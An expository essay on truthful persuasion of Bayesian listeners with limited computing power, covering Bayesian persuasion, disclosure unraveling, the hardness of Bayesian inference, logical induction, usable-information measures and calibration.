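# Truthful persuasion of Bayesian listeners with limited computing power

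## What limits does a truthful speaker face, and what must the listener be able to compute?

Truthful persuasion means trying to change what someone believes or does by telling them only true things. A drug company does it when it chooses which trials to run, and a car dealer does it by mentioning the new tyres but not the gearbox. Economists model such cases with a sender and a receiver. The sender knows more, or can find out more, and decides what to say. The receiver hears the message, revises its beliefs and acts. The sender prefers some of these actions to others.

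If the receiver reasons perfectly, probability theory caps how often a selective but true message can produce a strong belief, and under some conditions the sender gains nothing by staying silent. The proofs assume that the receiver can carry out any calculation. Real receivers have limited computing power, and some senders have far more. This section therefore goes through the proofs step by step and notes what the receiver has to compute at each one.

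A Bayesian receiver holds its beliefs as probabilities. Call each way the world might be a state: the defendant is guilty, say, or innocent. The prior is the probability that the receiver gives a state before the message, the posterior is the probability afterwards, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

posterior of a state = prior of the state × P(message | state) / P(message)

P(message | state) is the probability that the sender sends this message when that state is true. P(message) is the overall probability of the message, which the receiver computes by summing prior × P(message | state) over every state. To use the rule, the receiver therefore needs a view of how the sender would behave in every state, including those that aren't true.

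### A sender who commits to a policy

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the sender a lot of power by letting them fix a disclosure policy before learning the state. The policy sets the probability of each message in each possible state. The receiver sees the policy and then the message, which the sender cannot distort or withhold.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both start with a 0.3 probability of guilt. The judge wants the just verdict, so she convicts if the evidence brings her probability of guilt to at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts.) The prosecutor chooses the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

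The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 percent of the time if the investigation settles the question. The prosecutor does best with a partially informative test that has two possible reports, "guilty" and "innocent". A guilty defendant always gets the report "guilty", and an innocent one gets it with probability 3/7. Among 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get the report "guilty". The judge's posterior after a "guilty" report is therefore exactly 0.5, and she convicts all 60, even though she knows that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

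She has made no mistake. Her verdict is correct in 70 cases out of 100 (30 guilty convicted, 40 innocent acquitted), but it would have been correct just as often if she had acquitted everyone, so only the prosecutor has benefited from the investigation.

Could a cleverer test get him 65 percent? It could not, and the reason is a short piece of algebra. Multiply both sides of Bayes' rule by P(message):

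P(message) × posterior of the state = prior of the state × P(message | state)

If we sum both sides over all the messages the sender might send, the right side becomes the prior, because the probabilities of the messages in a given state sum to 1. The left side becomes the average posterior, with each message weighted by how often it occurs. So under a known disclosure policy, the average posterior equals the prior. This is the average-belief rule. If some messages raise the receiver's belief, others must lower it by enough to keep the weighted average at the prior.

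Kamenica and Gentzkow call a spread of posteriors "Bayes plausible" if it averages to the prior. They prove that Bayesian rationality imposes no other restriction, since every such spread results from some policy. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) traces this result to a "splitting lemma" by Aumann, Maschler and Stearns.

Let q be the prior of some claim, t the level of belief that the sender needs, and T the probability that the message brings the posterior to t or higher. The posterior is at least t when the message succeeds and at least 0 otherwise, so the average posterior is at least t × T. Since the average posterior equals q, T can be at most q/t. For the prosecutor, this cap is 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent. His test reaches it because the judge's belief is exactly 0.5 whenever he convicts and exactly 0 whenever he acquits. A judge who required a belief of 0.9 would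 convict at most a third of the time. A claim with a prior of 1 in 100 can reach 0.95 in at most a little over 1 percent of cases, however many true messages the sender can choose from.

The cap averages over true and false claims. A sender whose claim is true may be able to make the receiver certain of it every time, which is unobjectionable. A receiver worried about being misled will care more about how often a *false* claim is believed, and the same reasoning bounds that too. When a message leaves the posterior at t or more, the claim is false with probability at most 1 − t. So the probability that the claim is both false and believed to at least degree t is at most (1 − t) × q/t. Dividing by 1 − q, the prior probability that the claim is false, gives a cap for false claims of q(1 − t) / (t(1 − q)). With the prosecutor's numbers, this cap is 3/7, exactly the rate at which his test incriminates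 the innocent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the cap to about 2.3 percent.

All these probabilities come from the receiver's prior, which Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the sender shares. If the prior is very inaccurate, the receiver can be wrong far more often than the caps imply.

The other strong assumption is commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it with cases where something outside the conversation holds the sender to its policy. American prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who cannot commit never gains more from persuasion than one who can. The 60 percent is therefore an upper limit for any form of communication between this prosecutor and this judge, though it may not be reachable. *Bayesian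 Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) covers a sender who may, with some probability, have run no experiment. A prosecutor in that position cannot follow the ideal policy, because it never lets a guilty defendant off and the prosecutor sometimes has nothing to show.

### A seller who chooses what to show

Thirty years before *Bayesian Persuasion*, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) studied a sender who cannot lie and does not commit to a policy beforehand. This sender already knows the state when choosing how much of the truth to tell. Both papers concluded that the sender ends up telling all of it.

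Used cars, for example, might come in four equally common qualities, worth 10, 20, 30 and 40 to a buyer. Each seller knows what the car is worth and has a certificate that proves it, which is free to show. Buyers pay what they expect the car to be worth. If every seller stays silent, buyers pay the average of 25, so owners of cars worth 40 gain by showing their certificates. The average among silent sellers then drops to 20, and owners of cars worth 30 gain by showing theirs. The average drops again to 15, owners of cars worth 20 do the same, and only sellers of cars worth 10 remain silent. Buyers then correctly infer that a silent seller's car is of the worst quality. Economists call this process unraveling.

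Vague statements help a speaker no more than silence does. Grossman imagines a monopolist who sells boxes of 0 to 100 apples and may print any true statement on the label. A box marked "at least six apples" must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. Buyers assume the lowest quality that fits the statement, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

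Milgrom's proof uses the average-belief rule instead of rounds. In the car example, no seller accepts less than the car's value, because showing the certificate would bring exactly that price. Buyers whose judgments are correct on average pay 25 on average, which is the cars' average value. Since no payment is below the car's value and the two averages are equal, no payment can be above it either. Every seller therefore gets the car's true value, and nothing that matters to the buyer stays hidden, whatever the sellers said or left out.

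Grossman restricts his result to statements that take almost no resources to communicate and check. His counterexample is a doctor explaining his contribution to the study of ulcers to a patient in detail, which might require teaching the patient four years of medical school. The patient would value the knowledge if it took no effort to acquire, but not enough to study for four years. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", so the buyer can always tell when something has been left out. Markets that don't meet these conditions often fall short of full disclosure.

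Milgrom considered one kind of limited receiver, a buyer who can take in only some of a product's test results. Suppose there are ten results and the buyer can take in three. Then there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the three best, and the buyer assumes that each of the other seven is no better than the weakest one shown. The proof assumes that the results are independent of one another given the product's quality, and that higher results are better news about quality. Apart from the limit on how many results he can take in, this buyer reasons perfectly, so he can work out what the salesman's choice implies about the results not shown.

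### What the receiver has to work out

Two different kinds of inference underlie both arguments. In inference from content, the listener works out what the disclosed facts imply by themselves. In inference from selection, the listener works out what follows from the sender's choice to disclose those facts and leave out others.

The Monty Hall problem shows the difference between updating on content and updating on selection. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and the contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must open one of the other doors without revealing it. He opens door 3 and shows a goat. A contestant who considers only the content, that the car is not behind door 3, gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each. But the host's selection is also evidence. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could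 have opened door 2 or door 3, and if he chooses at random he opens door 3 only half the time. Bayes' rule then gives door 2 a probability of 2/3, so the contestant should switch.

A contestant who considers only the content of the host's message also breaks the average-belief rule. Her belief that the car is behind door 1 goes from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever door the host opens, so she could predict the change in advance. She is in effect setting P(message | state) to 1 for every state that the revealed goat does not rule out, but the derivation of the rule uses the true probabilities.

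In the prosecutor's case, the judge has to make the two inferences together. The report "guilty" has no fixed meaning by itself, so she has to know that the test gives it for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent. She can then compute the probability of guilt as 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7), which is 0.5. Because the sender publishes its policy, she doesn't have to guess its motives, but she does have to work out what the policy implies for each report. That may take a lot of computation if the policy is more complicated than two numbers.

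The used-car buyer gets no published policy and has to reconstruct one. If the seller says the car is "worth at least 20", the buyer learns that it is worth 20, 30 or 40. The buyer can then infer that it is worth 20, because an owner of a 40 car would have said so, and once 40 is ruled out, so would an owner of a 30 car. Each step relies on a guess about what other buyers would pay after statements that this seller never made. A buyer might instead assume the worst, as Grossman's apple buyers do, but must then find the worst quality consistent with what the seller said, which is easy with four price levels but may not be with a thick technical file.

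*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) describes the usual order of play, in which the receiver forms the posterior and then picks an action. The best action has the highest expected payoff, and finding it means averaging each option's payoff over all the states. In the two-action model in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021), the receiver accepts an offer if the average benefit is zero or more. Milgrom includes the same requirement in his definition of equilibrium, where the buyer has to listen to the report, draw a conclusion that fits the salesman's strategy, and buy the best amount given that conclusion. He does this to rule out equilibria in which the buyer resolves to ignore the salesman.

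The sender must also anticipate the receiver's choice. The prosecutor's test is designed for a judge who convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and it would never persuade a judge who required 0.51. Babichenko and colleagues prove that a sender who knows nothing about the receiver's payoffs has no policy that does reliably well when there are many states. A sender who knows which states make acceptance more attractive to the receiver can do much better. On a scale where the sender's best possible payoff is 1, it can limit its loss to 1/e, or about 0.37, compared with a sender who knows the payoffs exactly.

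### Easy problems and hard ones

All of this is easy with two or four states. But a used car described by 50 yes-or-no facts has 2⁵⁰ possible states, about a quadrillion, and the denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over all of them. Some problems have a shortcut that makes the sum easy, while for others no one knows of one. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, provides the terms for distinguishing these cases.

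A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its cube. For an input of size 50, the cube is 125,000 steps, which a phone completes almost instantly. Trying every combination of 50 yes-or-no facts means checking 2⁵⁰ cases, more than a quadrillion, and each further fact doubles the work. Theorists treat polynomial time as the rough boundary of what is practical, and a computationally bounded receiver can carry out only polynomial-time calculations. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time method answers. One example is whether there is a road route of under 300 kilometres between two towns, which navigation software routinely answers.

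NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a proposed solution is quick to check. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates this with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. Strictly, the problem in NP is Sudoku on grids of any size. Every problem in P is also in NP.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of an employee at Meta who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Trying every group of 300 would take far too long, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is also NP-hard.

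If a task is NP-hard, no fast general method for it exists unless P equals NP, though many individual cases may still be easy. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that they differ, and in late November the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability of this at 96 percent (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

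It also does not mean that the task needs exponential time. For years, many theorists assumed that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part conditions, does need it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted that assumption in October with a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. This has had no practical effect so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm for the same task still amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

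The class #P (say "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions there are. Suppose a manager has 30 workers, 30 jobs, and a list of who can do what. Finding one way to give everybody a suitable job is quick. Counting all the ways is as hard as any problem in #P, and so at least as hard as anything in NP. This count is called the permanent of the manager's table, and there has been progress on proving outright that permanents are hard to compute. As Aaronson reports, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November 2026 that no polynomial-size formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent in general, though this doesn't rule out other kinds of program. Counting matters to a Bayesian because, when all states are equally likely, the posterior from content alone is the number of states that fit the facts and make the claim true,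 divided by the number of states that fit the facts.

NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, but a sender who wants to keep something from a receiver needs a problem that is hard in nearly every case. A one-way function is quick to compute but, for typical results, impractical to reverse. The standard candidate is multiplying two primes. Working out 7,919 × 6,841 by hand takes a couple of minutes, but recovering the two primes from 54,173,879 could take hundreds of trial divisions, and with primes of several hundred digits no ordinary computer has a practical method. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ, which is itself unproven. Any particular candidate may also fail. A large quantum computer would factor such products quickly, and Basu and Sabin point out that AI could find shortcuts through the problems behind today's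 encryption even if P and NP differ.

A speaker who picks two 300-digit primes and publishes their product has, in one sense, told the whole truth, because the product determines both primes. A receiver with unlimited computing power would know them immediately, but a computationally bounded receiver could not find either one if factoring is as hard as it seems.

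## How hard is it to work out what a set of facts implies?

Suppose a speaker picks two four-digit primes at random, publishes their product, 39,888,977, and asks a listener for the last digit of the smaller prime. Only one pair of primes has this product, 7,019 × 5,683, so the answer must be 3. A listener who cannot factor the product learns almost nothing about that digit and still gives each possibility a probability near one in four. Every four-digit prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and a product ending in 7 rules out none of these, because the two primes can end in 1 and 7 or in 3 and 9, and either digit can belong to the smaller prime.

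A phone can factor this number instantly, so the number is too small to protect a secret. Protecting one requires a product with many hundreds of digits, and the safe size grows as factoring methods improve.

The speaker doesn't have to be better at factoring than the listener, because the speaker chose the primes first and then multiplied them. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) cites Russell Impagliazzo's general version of this observation, which is that one-way functions exist exactly when someone can quickly produce hard problems together with their solutions.

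A one-way function may still reveal part of its input, as the product above reveals that both primes are odd. The definition only requires that nobody can quickly recover a whole input. In 1989 Goldreich and Levin showed how, for any one-way function, to compute a few bits from the input that a polynomial-time listener who sees only the output cannot tell from coin flips. Cryptographers call the real bits and the coin flips computationally indistinguishable, which means that they differ, but no test that the listener can run in practical time can detect the difference. Goldreich and Levin's result doesn't guarantee this for the last digit of a prime factor, though there is no known way to guess that digit well without finding the factors.

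### Inference from ordinary facts

Most facts that speakers disclose have nothing to do with primes. Computer scientists study the general case using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends directly on the first. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. A network of 50 yes-or-no quantities with few arrows may need only a few hundred numbers to give the probabilities of all 2⁵⁰ combinations, but such a short description does not guarantee that the posterior is quick to compute.

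Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each attended a meeting with probability 1/2, independently. A truthful speaker says that at least one of them was there, and that if Ann and Ben were both there, so was Cara. There are eight possible attendance lists. The first statement rules out the empty list, and the second rules out the list with Ann and Ben but not Cara. Cara is on four of the remaining six, so the probability that she attended rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With 50 people and 200 such statements, the same method requires checking about a quadrillion lists.

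We can turn this into a network by drawing an arrow from each person to every statement that mentions them, and from each statement to one final quantity that is true exactly when all the statements are. (With many statements, a chain of intermediate quantities keeps the tables small.) The probability that the final quantity is true is the share of lists that fit, here 6/8.

In 1990 Gregory Cooper used this kind of construction to prove that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Each statement is a three-part condition like those in 3-SAT, and the final variable has a nonzero probability of being true exactly when some list of true/false values satisfies every condition. A fast method for computing that probability would therefore solve 3-SAT. Multiplying the probability by the number of possible lists gives the number that satisfy every condition, so exact inference is at least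 as hard as counting solutions. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is #P-hard. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) adapts Roth's argument to a broader family of models and proves that even approximate inference in those models is #P-hard.

A truthful speaker's statements cannot contradict one another, so the listener knows in advance that at least one list fits, but counting the lists that fit can still be hard. Suppose there are 50 switches, each on or off with equal probability, and a set of lamps that each light up if at least one of their two switches is on. Turning on all the switches lights every lamp. But *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks* includes two-layer networks of this kind among the hard cases, using a counting problem from Roth's paper. Even deciding whether the probability that every lamp is lit exceeds a given level is PP-hard. PP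 is a class of problems about whether most of the possibilities have some property, and it includes all of NP. The judge in the prosecutor example faces a question of this form, since she only needs to know whether the probability of guilt reaches 0.5.

Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that settling for a rough answer doesn't make the problem easy in general. Suppose a fast method could estimate any posterior with an error below 0.5. In a large version of the meeting example, the listener could first estimate the probability that Ann attended, given that all the statements are true. If the estimate is above 0.5, the true probability is above zero, so at least one list that fits the statements includes Ann, and the listener puts her on the list. If the estimate is 0.5 or lower, the true probability is below 1, so at least one list that fits excludes her, and the listener leaves her off. The listener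 then does the same for Ben, with Ann's attendance fixed, and continues through everyone else. Fifty rough estimates produce a complete list that satisfies every statement, so the method would solve 3-SAT quickly.

Always answering "one half" gives an error of at most 0.5, and unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a smaller error in the worst case. The argument also covers truthful speakers, since it works whenever the statements are consistent. If they aren't, the procedure ends with a list that breaks at least one of them, which is easy to check.

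Exact inference remains easy in some networks. If no two quantities in a network are connected by more than one route, and few arrows lead into each, a procedure that passes messages along the arrows finds exact posteriors in polynomial time. Exact posteriors can also be found in polynomial time in networks of low treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that their hardness result applies to networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. They give a fast randomised method for approximating inference in networks without such extreme probabilities. The meeting example has many of them, because an attendance list makes each statement either certainly true or certainly false. A listener whose evidence is all somewhat noisy may therefore have an easier task than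 one who receives strict logical constraints.

Instead of computing probabilities, a listener could draw samples, such as a few typical attendance lists that fit the facts. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* suggests that for Bayesian networks, sampling is roughly as hard as computing probabilities. Under standard assumptions, though, some other distributions are quick to sample from even though their probabilities are slow to compute.

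All these hardness results concern worst cases. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) accepts Cooper's result and the one on approximation, but argues that work on faster algorithms is still worthwhile. It describes a way to find and break up the parts of a network that slow down a sampling method. Inference can also become tractable when the evidence strongly favours one explanation. In one model of how people infer goals from actions, working out someone's many simultaneous goals is generally intractable, but not if one combination of goals is much more probable than the rest.

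How much this should reassure a listener depends on who chose the facts. Evidence that nobody selected may well have a structure that makes its implications easy to work out, but a speaker who wants to make them hard to work out can construct the evidence using a one-way function.

### Uncertainty about logic

The listener in the factoring example assigns a probability of 1/4 to something that logically follows from what they know. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because if A implies B, the probability of B must be at least that of A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. This assumes that the reasoner already knows every consequence of what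 it believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two reasons someone might not know what a computer will print. They may not have seen the input, which is uncertainty about the world that only observation can remove. Or they may know the program and the input but not have worked out the result, which is logical uncertainty that thinking alone can reduce.

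The usual defence of the probability axioms is that anyone who breaks them can be offered a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that by this standard every listener with limited computing power is irrational, because a bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the listener doesn't. Someone who gives a probability of 1/4 to "the smaller prime ends in 3" should be willing to sell a ticket for 30 cents that pays a dollar if this is true. The speaker who chose the primes knows that it is true and buys the ticket, so the listener is certain to lose 70 cents.

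Arguments also can't persuade a perfect Bayesian, because it is logically omniscient and has already drawn every conclusion that follows from its evidence. But scientists do change their minds when they learn what known facts imply. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, and the explanation still counted as strong evidence for the new theory. A speaker can change a limited listener's mind in the same way, without disclosing any new facts.

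The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker consistency condition for limited reasoners. In 1967 Leonard Savage asked for a version of probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. Ian Hacking suggested in the same year that a reasoner must respect an implication only once they have established it, and he looked for weaker forms of the Dutch book condition. His rule permits the listener's 1/4, but it equally permits 1/100 or 99/100, so it doesn't guide a listener who has not yet found a proof.

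Logical induction attempts to supply this guidance. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market that opens every day. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 25 cents represents a probability of 1/4. A slow deductive process publishes theorems as the market runs. A trader is a rule that decides what to buy and sell based on past and present prices. Its possible gains and losses on a given day are those it would have under each way the sentences could still turn out, given the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if, over time, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit its prices.

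This is the Dutch book condition with a limit on the bookmaker's computing power. It implies, for example, that prices converge, because otherwise a simple trader could keep buying a share at a low price and selling it at a high one. It also implies that the probabilities obey the ordinary laws of probability in the limit. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner learns to give each of them about a 10 percent probability of being a 7. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the shares don't just pay out when someone proves the sentence. Prices would then measure whether a sentence is provable, and shares in sentences that nobody can prove or refute would be worthless.

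Garrabrant and colleagues also construct a reasoner that meets the criterion. Their algorithm lists all the polynomial-time traders, gives each a budget, and merges them into one firm. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm cannot gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because each trader's trades must vary continuously with prices. The firm's gains over all days add up to at most a dollar, so no trader in it can exploit the market.

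The algorithm is little help to a listener who has to decide something today. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical", and its guarantees concern the long run. They also prove that no logical inductor can have a computable deadline by which every provable sentence has a price close to a dollar. With such a deadline, a program could determine whether any given sentence is provable by checking its price at the deadline, and no program can determine this for every sentence.

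The criterion also suits persuasion poorly, because it protects the reasoner only from traders who work in polynomial time and start with nothing but public information. A speaker who generated the primes and remembers them has private information. If that speaker publishes a new product every day, a logical inductor should settle near 1/4 for each possible last digit, which is sensible, but the speaker can still win every bet.

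### Information that a limited listener can use

Shannon's information theory also ignores how hard it is to work out what a message implies. It measures uncertainty, or entropy, in bits. Two equally likely options make one bit and four make two, so the last digit of the smaller prime carries two bits of uncertainty. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, as the drop in the second's entropy when an ideal reasoner learns the first. By this measure, the product reveals both bits. Publishing the factors as well adds no information, since they are a function of the product. More generally, by a theorem called the data processing inequality, no computation on a message can increase the information it carries about anything else.

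Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition by limiting the observer to a set V of prediction rules, such as all those that run in polynomial time. A rule scores log₂(1/p) on each prediction, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. A perfect prediction scores 0 and a one-in-four guess scores 2. Write H_V(Y) for the lowest average score that any rule in V achieves when predicting Y with no help, and H_V(Y | X) for the lowest when the rule also sees X. The V-information from X to Y is the improvement:

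I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V-information equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible rule. For a listener who cannot factor, H_V is about 2 bits both before and after the product appears, so the product carries about 0 bits of V-information about the last digit. The pair of factors carries 2 bits. Computing the factors therefore raises the usable information from about 0 to 2 bits, although the mutual information stays the same. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, but only the decrypted text helps a reader predict those plans.

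Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead describes this as making existing information more usable, and states that it does not conflict with the data processing inequality. The disagreement is about wording, and on either description, a speaker who does a calculation for the listener may help more than one who provides more data.

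V-information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that a rule in V can always ignore X. A listener who uses the best rule in V therefore loses nothing on average by hearing a message, although individual messages can still do harm. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the single-case version of the measure can be negative, which means that the predictor would have done better to ignore the input. The result for the average also assumes that the listener has already found the best rule in V, and V-information doesn't measure the work of finding it.

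Cryptographers had measured uncertainty for limited observers long before this. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin flips. If it stretches 100 random bits into a million, the string has 100 bits of true entropy. To a limited observer, it appears to have a million bits of entropy, and this larger figure is its pseudoentropy.

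Agrawal, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unifying computational entropies via Kullback-Leibler divergence* that a limited observer can easily check a proposed input of a one-way function by running the function. The observer can therefore tell the right answer from a random one, so the answer as a whole has no noticeable pseudoentropy beyond its true entropy. The extra pseudoentropy appears when the observer receives the answer in short pieces. Similarly, a listener who hears that 5,683 is a factor can confirm it with one division, but a listener who hears only that the factor's last digit is 3 can't check it that way.

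The most developed recent measure comes from Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They ask how an observer with a time limit T would describe some data X as briefly as possible in two parts: a program P that assigns probabilities to data, and the extra bits needed to pick out the actual data given those probabilities. The best program P* minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

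over all programs that run within the limit. The first term, for P*, is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that this observer can learn from them. The second is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the n-bit output of a pseudorandom generator has time-bounded entropy of almost n bits and epiplexity close to a small constant. A polynomial-time listener therefore finds nothing to learn in it. The generator is a fixed program, yet it turns a seed with k bits of apparent randomness into an output with roughly n. Shannon entropy, by contrast, cannot increase when a function is applied.

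Such a string has a short explanation, the generator and its seed, but the listener may be unable to tell that it does. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when it is hard on average to compute the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a set polynomial time. If one-way functions exist, every fast method gets this length wrong for a noticeable share of strings.

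Some computations produce learnable patterns rather than noise. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is black or white and changes at every step according to its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. They ran three of the 256 possible rules for 48 steps each. The models learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power, and their epiplexity was high.

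The order of the data matters as well, which is impossible in Shannon's theory. Bayes' rule is a rearrangement of the fact that there are two ways to compute the probability of an input x together with its output f(x):

P(x) × P(f(x) | x) = P(f(x)) × P(x | f(x))

If f is one-way, the left side is easy to compute, because one can pick x and then run the function. The last term on the right requires working back from f(x) to x, which is hard. Finzi and colleagues prove that when f is a one-way permutation (a one-way function in which every output comes from exactly one input), a polynomial-time observer faces more total entropy in the backward order than in the forward order. If an efficient model gave the correct x a decent probability given f(x), one could invert f by sampling from the model. So any efficient model that is accurate in the forward direction must violate the equation for at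 least one x, by a factor that, as inputs get longer, eventually exceeds any fixed power of their length.

This matters for the receivers in the economists' proofs if their computing power is limited. Such a receiver can be able to compute the exact prior and message probabilities quickly for any state and still be unable to compute the posterior.

In an experiment with eight steps of rule 30, which researchers believe to be one-way, a neural network learned to predict the final row from the first as well as theory allows, but its predictions of the first row from the last remained measurably worse than the theoretical limit. When Finzi and colleagues ran the rule forwards for four steps and hid some of the 32 starting cells, the computing power needed for the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

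Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess games in two formats, with the final position either before or after the moves. Both formats contain the same facts. Models that saw the position first made worse predictions but learned more structure, and were later better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be useful for any particular task.

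What a listener can learn from data also depends on what other information they have. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies epiplexity to an investor who studies the output of a market simulator. The investor may have a lot to learn from the simulated price paths alone, but the epiplexity of the same paths can fall sharply once the simulator's code is public.

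## Do the limits survive if the listener knows how little it can compute?

A receiver who cannot compute the correct posterior can still check how often its beliefs turn out to be right. Beliefs are calibrated if, for each probability p, a share p of the claims given that probability turn out true. For example, a weather forecaster who cannot predict the atmosphere exactly is still calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain, and the other forecast probabilities are equally accurate. People can take such forecasts at face value.

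The caps that apply to an ideal Bayesian also apply to a receiver with limited computing power if its beliefs are calibrated. Suppose a sender makes many claims, of which a share q are true. After each message m, the receiver forms a belief b(m) by any method within its computing power. Assume that b is calibrated on the messages this sender sends, so that for every value v, a share v of the claims to which the receiver assigns probability v are true.

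Now sort the claims by how strongly the receiver believes them. The claims with belief v make up a share P(b = v) of the total, and a fraction v of them are true. Adding up the true claims at every level of belief gives all the true claims there are:

sum over v of P(b = v) × v = q

The left side is the receiver's average belief, so the average-belief rule holds although nobody has computed a posterior. The caps then follow as they did for the ideal receiver. Beliefs of t or higher contribute at least t × P(b ≥ t) to an average of q, so

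P(b ≥ t) ≤ q/t

and, since at most a share 1 − t of the claims believed that strongly are false,

P(b ≥ t and the claim is false) ≤ q(1 − t)/t

If one claim in ten is true and the receiver acts only when it is at least 90 percent sure of a claim, the sender can get it to act at most 11.1 percent of the time, and to act on a false claim at most 1.1 percent of the time. This result is stronger in one respect than the one for an ideal Bayesian, because q is the actual share of true claims rather than the receiver's prior, which might be badly wrong.

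A calibrated receiver that can't make sense of a message can keep its belief at q. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) notes that a predictor that always gives the overall average is fully calibrated. The listener who saw the product of two primes and stayed at one in four for each last digit behaved like this predictor. On this argument, a lack of computing power makes a receiver ignorant but not systematically wrong.

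A receiver can also apply the idea to a sender's own forecasts. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies a receiver who has no prior and doesn't know the sender's policy. The receiver tests the sender by comparing past forecasts with what happened, and follows new ones only while the record is good enough. In the paper's example, each day's weather is the same as the previous day's with probability 0.8, so an honest forecaster says 80 percent after rain and 20 percent after a dry day. Over ten days, a forecaster who says only 60 or 40 percent also passes the test, because it rains on three of the five days with a 60 percent forecast. A forecaster who says 100 or 0 percent fails.

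Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, a calibrated sender can blur the honest forecasts together but cannot make them more extreme. If the penalty for failing the test is large enough, the sender's highest possible payoff is what it would get in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model with the honest forecasts as its information. The test therefore substitutes for the sender's commitment in that model. But passing the test doesn't show that the sender knows anything, because Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster with no knowledge of how the outcomes arise can still produce calibrated forecasts.

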